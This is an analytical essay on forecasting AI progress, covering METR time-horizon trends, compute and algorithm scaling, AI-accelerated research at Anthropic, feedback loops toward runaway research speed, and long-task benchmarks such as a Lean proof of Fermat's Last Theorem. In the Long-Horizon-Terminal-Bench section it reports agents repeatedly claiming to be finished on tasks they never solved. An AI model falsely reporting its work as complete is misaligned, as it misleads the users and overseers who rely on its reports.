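Each row costs 90 times as much as the one above it. The gain on ten-step tasks halves each time, while the length doubles.

If developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, the error rate shrinks by a fixed proportion each year and the length of tasks models can complete grows by a fixed proportion. Fogelson and colleagues offer this as a simple explanation of METR's exponential trend. Under this explanation, the trend can continue even as each additional dollar adds less to task length. With α at 0.15, ten times the training compute increases the length of tasks models can complete by only about 40%.

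A small drop in a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, can accompany a large gain in ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in predicting text is key to understanding progress in AI. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. The loss therefore fell by less than a quarter between an early chatbot and models that do original mathematics, though later stages of training also contributed to the gain in ability.

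Lewis's complaint that AI capability has no natural scale applies well here, but a particular buyer usually has one. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants the code to be correct. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so a very expensive model and a much cheaper one eventually become almost equally useful to this engineer. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and that time has no upper limit.

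Where performance has a ceiling, better hardware and shared algorithms let cheap models approach it too, so a developer that spent far more on training has only a temporary lead. In chess, for example, a budget smartphone can already beat a world champion. Engines may keep improving for a long time, but a stronger one is worth nothing to someone who only wants to beat people. The case for ever larger training runs is weak if buyers mainly want short tasks done well, but much stronger if they want month-long projects.

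The simple theory predicts the shape of the trend correctly but greatly underestimates its speed. Even if training compute doubles every six months, the 90-fold increase needed to double task length would take more than three years, but task length has doubled every seven months. Most of the progress must therefore come from something other than more training compute.

### Compute, reinforcement learning and better algorithms

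Measurements of real models close part of the gap. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family were trained in nearly the same way, so most of the differences between them came from compute. The horizon had an elasticity of about 0.45 with respect to training compute, three times what the loss formula suggests, so doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times the compute.

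A single slope fitted all 30 data points well (an R² of 0.91), but the gains began to flatten for the largest models. One likely reason is that the Llama models were all trained on the same body of text, which is inefficient for the largest ones. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.95. The evidence is thin, because it covers only two model families and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores.

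At an elasticity of 0.45, a fourfold increase in compute each year would multiply horizons by 1.9 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as a further 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. *Algorithms* here means any change of method that gets the same result from less compute, such as a better network design. Together, these amount to a 14-fold increase, which would multiply horizons by 3.3 a year, the same rate as METR's seven-month doubling. The estimate for algorithms agrees with earlier work, but it comes from the same theory, so the match isn't an independent test.

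By 2026, algorithms seem to have mattered even more, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had dominated recent gains, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. He still considers compute extremely important for AI research. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the 10^26 figure covers every stage of training. Another commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

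Other developers may depend more on compute than Anthropic does. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures.

The second stage of training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to produce more of the kinds of output that score well. This is easiest when a program can score the output, as in mathematics and coding. Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of these gains. Using Kaplan's figures, The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, so the whole gap arose after pretraining.

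Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that this score rises by a roughly fixed amount each time compute grows by a given factor, so steady gains on the index already reflect exponentially growing effort. Epoch compares the scores with the compute used for each model to estimate how much progress came from compute and how much from software.

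Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Reasoning models arrived at about this time, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that the cause is hard to isolate because developers also turned to heavier reinforcement learning and much more test-time compute within a few months.

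Progress on one of the four measures in that analysis, the coding test WeirdML, didn't speed up. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If that explains the result, reinforcement learning improves models most on the kind of work they practised, and its gains may not carry over to every long task.

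In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress comes after pretraining. Among open reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress would therefore have happened even if pretraining loss had not fallen. The other half came with lower loss, which a developer can get from more compute or better pretraining methods. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for closed frontier models.

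### How far tokens can replace training

Using more tokens can also produce some of these gains. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,000 tokens to reach a score of 70%. Models trained with about 10^24, a tenth as many, used 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score, or about 14 times as many.

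Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, which doesn't match those two counts. Both figures fall within the range given earlier by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated that cutting training compute tenfold would require ten to 100 times as much test-time compute.

Whether that is a good deal depends on how often people use the model. Suppose one model costs $100 million to train and $0.10 per answer, while another costs $10 million to train but needs 14 times as many tokens at the same price per token, or $1.40 per answer. The first model costs $90 million more to train but $1.30 less per answer, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 69 million answers. In practice, a smaller model also costs less per token, which raises the number of answers needed to break even.

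The comparison on GPQA mixes models from many developers and dates. Models trained with more compute are often newer and use better algorithms, so part of their apparent advantage may come from the algorithms rather than the compute. gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them together. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as many points per extra token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more per extra token.

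The larger model's advantage per token generally appeared on harder benchmarks, where the smaller model gained little from more tokens. So the rate at which extra tokens can substitute for a larger model holds only over a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period, though usually later for newer models.

For agents' work, tokens may substitute for training compute at a more favourable rate. AISI's cyber tests implied that the elasticity of a model's horizon with respect to tokens is 0.65. If the elasticity for training compute is 0.45, five times the tokens would lengthen the horizon about as much as ten times the training compute. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and tasks.

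Developers can also use tokens to produce training data. A model uses many tokens on hard problems, a checker keeps the correct solutions, and the developer trains the next model to find them with fewer tokens. The developer then pays once for work that users would otherwise pay for on every attempt. Ruiloba Portilla finds that falling prices and smaller models make this increasingly practical, but we can't tell from public data how much developers do it.

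### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether progress is slowing comes from inside Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

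METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

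With models from all developers included, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

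METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Even so, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the redacted parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Only a benchmark trend and METR's judgment remain public. I would give that judgment more weight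 than the trend alone, since METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but readers have to take the 80% figure on trust.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to work that is less clear-cut.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, offered a rival explanation after METR's report appeared. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. The public scores fit this explanation about as well as METR's. The two lead to different expectations, because a single boost from a new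 training method should fade once developers have exploited it, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

### If compute growth slows

Fourfold growth in compute each year can't go on for long. Ten years of it would be a millionfold increase. Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons, using a model with two parts. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, it follows that:

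future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means the logarithmic rate. If compute slows from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and horizons that doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

The researchers applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, models reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. It is longer because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress toward it happens at the slower rate.

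The 2029 date already looks too late. Faisal reports a working week for GPT-6 Astra, and a working month is about two doublings beyond that. If the new task collection is comparable with the old one, models would reach a working month by early 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, or by mid-2027 at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. A slowdown in compute after 2028 might therefore come too late to delay that milestone, though it could still delay milestones for longer tasks.

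Reinforcement learning may become too expensive to scale up sooner than pretraining does. A model learns from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning an agent might write a million tokens before it gets a single pass or fail. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

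If reinforcement learning starts at a millionth of the cost of pretraining, scaling it up a millionfold makes the two costs equal and doubles the total training cost. Scaling it up another tenfold multiplies that total by 5.5. Longer tasks should make this worse, since each result takes more tokens to produce.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, if reinforcement learning or test-time compute drove the fast growth of 2024 and 2025, horizons could go back to doubling every seven months once the gains from them run out. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that growth had not slowed by November 2026. Costs had not risen sharply at Anthropic either, where most of that year's models used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including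 reinforcement learning.

Money for compute is also still available. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in part of 2026. Fogelson and colleagues think everything else depends on revenue, because spending can keep growing exponentially only as long as customers pay for the results.

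### Whether better research can outrun diminishing returns

METR found that the pace of progress doubled without a doubling in compute growth. This fits poorly with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which the first can't happen without the second. Even with human researchers added, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But the model deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI does the research, and Anthropic's staff can use AI to get more research done without hiring people.

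Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra assumes two to three times. Research also needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

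Ten times the labour for twice the progress is a severely diminishing return. Hiring could not realistically supply that much labour, and Cotra doubts that any number of new employees could have had the same effect. But when AI does the work, each improvement in the models also increases the supply of labour for the next one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if compute doubles too. Counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth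 in *training* compute, and it would partly restore the case that progress depends on compute. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's report made Davidson much more confident about the first link. For the second, a doubling of pace without faster compute growth rules out the view that labour is useless unless compute keeps up, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress later. The third link looked only slightly stronger than before.

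Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on a number that Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls *r*. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort that goes into research. Suppose that hardware is fixed, AI does all the research, and research effort rises in step with efficiency. An initial doubling of effort then sets off these further gains:

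| Round | Gain in efficiency if *r* = 0.7 | Gain in efficiency if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 times | 2.30 times |
| 2 | 1.40 times | 2.71 times |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 3.31 times |
| All later rounds included | 5 times in total | no limit in the model |

Gains eventually level off if *r* is below one, though only after a fivefold gain in this example. If *r* is above one, each round is bigger than the last until something outside the model stops the growth.

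Estimates of *r* may be too high, because some algorithms work better the more compute a developer uses for training. In Davidson's invented example, a new network design improves efficiency by 10% in small training runs and fourfold in runs 100,000 times larger. If a company discovers such a method and then scales up its training, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the added compute and would not occur if hardware stayed fixed.

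Davidson expects the error to be small if companies compare models only a few months apart. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 operations and its successor with 3 × 10^25, and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the successor. The new methods then look 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the old scale, they might be 2.5 times as efficient, which is still a large gain. Davidson wants companies to publish the figure for the old scale, since outsiders can't calculate it.

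METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic also redacted that analysis. Davidson still thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable. Even if the feedback loop fades, he estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster.

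## Long tasks with a checker and without one

To automate AI research fully, agents would have to do some work that no program can score, such as choosing which question to study. The best results on very long jobs come from work with a *checker*, which is anything the agent can use along the way to find out whether a result is right. How far those results apply to work without a checker depends on what the checker contributes to them.

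### How a team of agents divides a proof

A proof assistant is about as good as a checker gets. The author writes every step of a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts or rejects the proof. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used a proof assistant called Lean to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort in 2024 to write a Lean version, which mathematicians expected to take years. Anthropic says the agents took 11 days.

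Their first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after people moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, had built with colleagues. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

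Suppose theorem A depends on theorems B and C. The platform records these dependencies, and agents use them to decide what to prove next. One agent can prove A from the *statements* of B and C before anyone has proved either, because a statement in Lean specifies exactly what a theorem provides. Other agents can work on B and C at the same time. Lean checks each proof, and A is fully proved once B and C are too. The agents therefore have little to negotiate when they merge their work, because Lean rejects any proof that doesn't establish the statement others relied on.

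Prove2Me also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up Lean's checking. It stores a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents can search for results that others have already proved. An agent that has lost its earlier context can use the record to work out where it left off.

The checker changes how errors add up. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If agents got each one right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked them, the chance of a flawless proof would be:

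0.999^29,500 ≈ 1.5 × 10^(−13)

When Lean rejects a proof, the agent can try again before anyone relies on the faulty one. If each try has a 50% chance of success, the whole project takes about 59,000 tries on average. Errors then add tries but don't ruin the project, as long as every theorem can be proved by some agent.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, so less than 3% went unused. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as in Mathlib, the main community library. This took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. The failed first attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.

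### What people contributed and what doesn't split

The agents worked from a simplified version of Wiles's proof by the mathematicians Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. During the run, Peng occasionally gave instructions about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". People had also built the platform, and they switched the project to it when the first approach stalled. So the agents neither found the overall argument nor changed their way of working when it failed, and Lean can't check either of those.

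Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Anthropic similarly contrasts this project with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. The Fermat project shows that agents can carry out an enormous plan, which the sceptic originally doubted, but it provides much less evidence that they can make such a plan.

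Adding agents helps only up to a point. If a project contains *W* hours of work, *N* agents share it and the longest chain of dependent steps takes *L* hours, then:

time needed ≥ the larger of *W* / *N* and *L*

Take an invented project of 1,000 theorems that take an hour each, where the longest chain has 60 theorems. Ten agents need at least 100 hours. Seventeen could finish in about 60 if the work divided perfectly, and a thousand would still need 60, because nobody can finish the last theorem in the chain without the other 59. (They can prove it early from unproved statements, as above, but only if somebody has already worked out what those statements should be.)

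Working out the statements is the hardest part to divide among agents. An agent that defines a concept badly can waste the effort of everyone who builds on that definition, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matches Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A reader who trusts Lean and that one statement doesn't have to read the 13 million lines.

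The Fermat project is hard to place on METR's scale of task length, which leaves out work that people can easily split. Once the graph of statements exists, thousands of its theorems are separate short tasks. Cotra doubted that large projects would generally divide this well, because people rely on a shared understanding that isn't in their records. Lean's records contain nearly everything the next worker needs. Few other kinds of work have such complete records, and even in this project the agents lost track of the work until they had a good way of tracking it.

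### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Software tests are a weaker checker, because they can show that a program gives the right output on certain inputs but not on every input. Adamczewski, Owen and Rein used them in MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, cryptography tools and bioinformatics software. The agent's version must match the original's output exactly, including on tests that the researchers hold back.

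Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of these tasks in 14 hours for $251, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Epoch AI and METR think a person would need two to 17 weeks. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour and works 40 hours a week, that is $9,600 to $81,600 of labour, so the agent cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much. The estimate of human time is uncertain by a factor of more than eight, but even two weeks is far longer than "a few minutes".

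One success doesn't show how often agents can complete such jobs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The 19-day run in the title cost $2,600.

For the current leaderboard, Epoch AI uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Agents have to write each one in two programming languages, which makes 30 tasks, and they get three attempts at each task. An attempt can use up to ten billion tokens and seven days. Even with limits this high, Adamczewski and colleagues describe the benchmark as not fully solved.

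A MirrorCode agent also skips a large part of ordinary software work, because the original program defines everything the new one should do. On a normal project, someone has to decide which features matter, how to handle odd inputs and when the program is good enough, and those decisions may turn out wrong months later. MirrorCode is therefore strong evidence about long implementation work, but little evidence about whether an agent could have designed the program.

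### A score at the end is not a checker

Agents did much worse on another set of tasks that a program can score. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 command-line tasks. Many start with a deliberately broken project, such as a climate-data pipeline that miscalculates droughts and heatwaves. In others, the agent rewrites three Python libraries or tries to survive as long as possible against a superhuman chess engine. The grader gives partial credit between 0 and 1, and a task counts as solved at 0.95.

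Agents had 90 minutes per task. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 13 tasks (28%), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved seven (15%), and the average model solved about 6%. Most runs made some progress, with only 31% scoring below 0.05. Fifty runs solved their task, and another 90 came close, scoring between 0.75 and 0.95.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that agents do well wherever a program can score their work, because the program does most of its scoring after the agent has finished. The tests that agents can see cover file formats, basic commands and a few simple examples. The hidden tests use harder inputs, with missing values, renamed fields or rotated images. An agent can pass every visible test and have no sign that its work is wrong. The program is useful to an evaluator for scoring, but the agent can hardly use it to check its work.

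Li and colleagues found runs that failed in this way. In 14 of them, the agent had scored at least 0.75, decided it was finished and stopped. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. But a lack of feedback can't explain most of the failures, because in 79% of the unsolved runs, time ran out while the agent was still working, usually far from a solution.

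A larger version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. It repaired faults in the original tasks, added 31 new ones and doubled the time limit to three hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks (48%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 (42%), compared with 15% before.

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from the new limit and the repairs. It solved 30% of the tasks in a group made up of the original tasks and one similar new one, twice its earlier rate, and used about eight times as many tokens per task across the whole benchmark. The rest of the gain came from 30 new *reconstruction* tasks, in which the agent must write a program that behaves like a hidden scientific or engineering tool, such as one that simulates how sound travels in a room. The agent receives six worked scenarios from the hidden tool, and the grader tests the program on three others.

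| Tasks solved | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (30 tasks) | 24 (80%) | 18 (60%) |
| Original tasks and one addition (47 tasks) | 13 (28%) | 14 (30%) |

On a reconstruction task, the agent can run its program on the six scenarios and compare the results before submitting. On most other tasks, it has to guess what the hidden tests will check. The two best models solved reconstruction tasks two to three times as often as other tasks, as one would expect if feedback during the work matters most.

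The comparison isn't controlled. The original tasks often involve large, unfamiliar projects, and reconstruction may be less work. The contrast is also much weaker for the other models. Averaged over all 15 models, the pass rate was about 22% on reconstruction and 17% on the whole benchmark. Examples to test against seem to help an agent that is already strong enough to use them.

The new version did give agents one piece of feedback on every task. Whenever an agent claimed to be finished, the scaffold ran the hidden tests and sent it back to work if they failed. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of seven minutes. On tasks it never solved, it claimed to be finished an average of 24 times, and MiniMax M3 averaged 58 on the tasks it never solved. Across all models and tasks, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed. In a large project, it helps little to learn only that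 something is wrong. The EdgeBench agent that reconstructed the gravitational-wave analysis made its best progress after it received separate scores that showed which part was wrong.

At least 83% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. The third hour accounted for 51% of all spending and 21% of the solutions, at about $708 per solution, compared with $90 in the first hour. Li and colleagues used list prices without the usual discount for text a model has recently processed, so the real gap is smaller.

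Counting failures multiplies the costs on these tasks, whereas it made little difference for most models on METR's tasks. A reliable scorer lets a buyer reject bad work, but the buyer has still paid for it, and only good feedback during the task would help the buyer decide when to stop. These tasks also have no measured human times, so the results can't be used to estimate a time horizon. They do show that the best agents available in October can fail at a computer-scored task, at least within three hours.

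### Work that people have to judge

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June 2026, before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

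The MirrorCode task that Opus 4.7 completed would also take a person several weeks, so length alone can't explain why METR expected a newer and stronger model to fail at research of similar duration. MirrorCode tasks come with a measure of success, while in research the agent has to choose one.

METR's later evaluations show a similar split. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reached the same conclusion from early results on InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test.

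The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

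The two statements can both be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth running. On that reading, models improved markedly within a year but still hadn't produced a test that METR wanted. The headline that no design was useful leaves out that improvement, though a reader who saw only the rating might conclude that agents can already do the job.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. LMCA contains over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts rate each argument, and a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match theirs. No proof or experiment can show that a rating is right, so LMCA uses expert opinion as the answer key.

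Judgment matters in software too, because code can pass its tests and still be hard to read, break the project's conventions or cause trouble later. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. A time horizon based on automatic tests therefore has less practical value, because some of the work that passes would need repair.

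Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection. People disagree about what this gap means, partly because of the difference in difficulty. If the employees' tasks are both harder to do and less verifiable, the comparison can't show which difference causes the gap.

### Is it the training?

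The usual explanation for these gaps is reinforcement learning, because a program can score millions of attempts at mathematics and coding problems but can't do the same for research plans. If this is right, models should improve quickly at mathematics and coding but not at planning research.

The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. But progress also didn't speed up on WeirdML, the coding test whose conditions recent training hadn't focused on, even though it is easy to score. Easy scoring may therefore not be enough for progress to speed up.

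Models have improved even at work that no program can score, so the strict version of this explanation is wrong. Todd (2026) collects examples in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. Scores on LMCA have risen steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR's ratings for evaluation design have also risen.

Todd thinks sceptics confuse AI being worse at hard-to-verify tasks with AI not improving at them, and puts it only a couple of years behind on such tasks. In this view, verifiability is a matter of degree. A unit test returns a result in seconds, an experiment might take a week, and a research programme might take years to prove its worth. The same training methods work in each case, but each score costs more and takes longer to get. In a week, a single machine can run about 10,000 one-minute tests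 but only one week-long experiment, so progress would be much slower, though it wouldn't stop.

The examples vary in quality. One benchmark measures research taste by how little computation a model's experiments need to reach a given result, and scores on it began to rise faster around the start of 2026. This is useful evidence about planning experiments, but the benchmark has a numerical score, so it is a verifiable task, though a slow one. On a set of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. That is rapid progress, but few law firms would accept that completion rate from an employee.

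Todd's commercial examples are weaker. AI-generated books now bring in about 10% of book revenue, but cheap books can sell in large numbers even if none of them is a good long piece of work. The chief executive of a large hedge fund called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026, but by May said that agents did in hours or days what had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months. This is one executive's account, and much financial analysis can be checked against numbers.

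Skills may also carry over from work that developers can score to work that they can't. A model that learns to test its ideas in code might design better experiments elsewhere. The research-taste benchmark is consistent with this, because its scores began rising faster at about the time that AI research at Anthropic sped up. But planning an efficient experiment may be unusually similar to coding, so this benchmark alone can't show that other kinds of judgment benefit too.

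All of this concerns feedback during *training*, but Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench suggests that feedback during the *work* matters separately. A program can score all of its tasks, so a developer could train models on them, but an agent working on a repair still can't see the hidden tests. It has to think of what might be wrong and build its own checks. AISI's experiments support this, since telling agents which exam answers were wrong helped them far more than letting them resubmit without feedback. In the Fermat project, the model, the theorem and the proof assistant were available from the start, but agents succeeded only once they could also see what others had finished and what remained.

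The two accounts suggest different remedies. If training is the obstacle, agents will need slower and more expensive training on judgment. If the obstacle is a lack of feedback during the work, users can help today's agents by writing better tests or reviewing the work at each stage. Reviews would make a long research project more like a series of short ones, but they would take up an expert's time. A study could test the two accounts by giving the same agent the same open-ended project with and without such reviews and comparing the final results.

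A third possible explanation, which has little to do with checking, is missing background knowledge. Agents on real jobs often lack what an employee knows about the customers, the code and earlier decisions. METR's contractors also lacked this knowledge, and they took far longer than the people who maintained the code. This could explain some of OpenAI's gap, and better access to a company's records might close that part without any improvement in judgment.

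The evidence best supports a mixture of explanations. Training explains why models improved first at mathematics and coding, but not why agents still fail at repair jobs that a program can score. Some of those failures are due to missing feedback, but that doesn't explain the weak results on philosophical arguments, where the model only has to rate a finished argument. Task length doesn't explain those results either, because a model that rates short arguments less well than people do has a problem with judgment at any length.

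It is harder to say how quickly judgment is improving, because expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and experts can disagree. METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

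## Which results would show that the limit has been passed

Sceptics and enthusiasts seldom say in advance which result would change their minds. The table gives a test and a threshold for each part of the claim. Other people could reasonably choose higher or lower thresholds, as long as they choose them before the results arrive.

| Test | Part of the claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
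| Reliability | Models are weak at long tasks | An agent succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks that take people three working days (24 hours) |
| Returns | Models gain less from extra time than people do | Between the 20th and 40th hour on one problem, an agent gains at least as many points as an expert |
| Cost | Longer tasks cost too much | An agent's cost, as a share of the human cost, is no higher on 40-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks |
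| Judgment | Models do well only where they can check their answers | An agent passes the other three tests on work that has no quick checker and that experts score |

Repeating these four tests on each new generation of models would show whether the gap is closing, so the forecast that none of this will change needs no separate test.

### Three days at 80%

An agent that passes 14 out of 14 different three-day tasks has probably met the reliability threshold, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% would do that only 4% of the time. Passing 28 out of 30 would be about as strong evidence. A further margin is needed because the human times may be wrong. If they are off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a measured horizon of 24 hours could be as short as ten hours.

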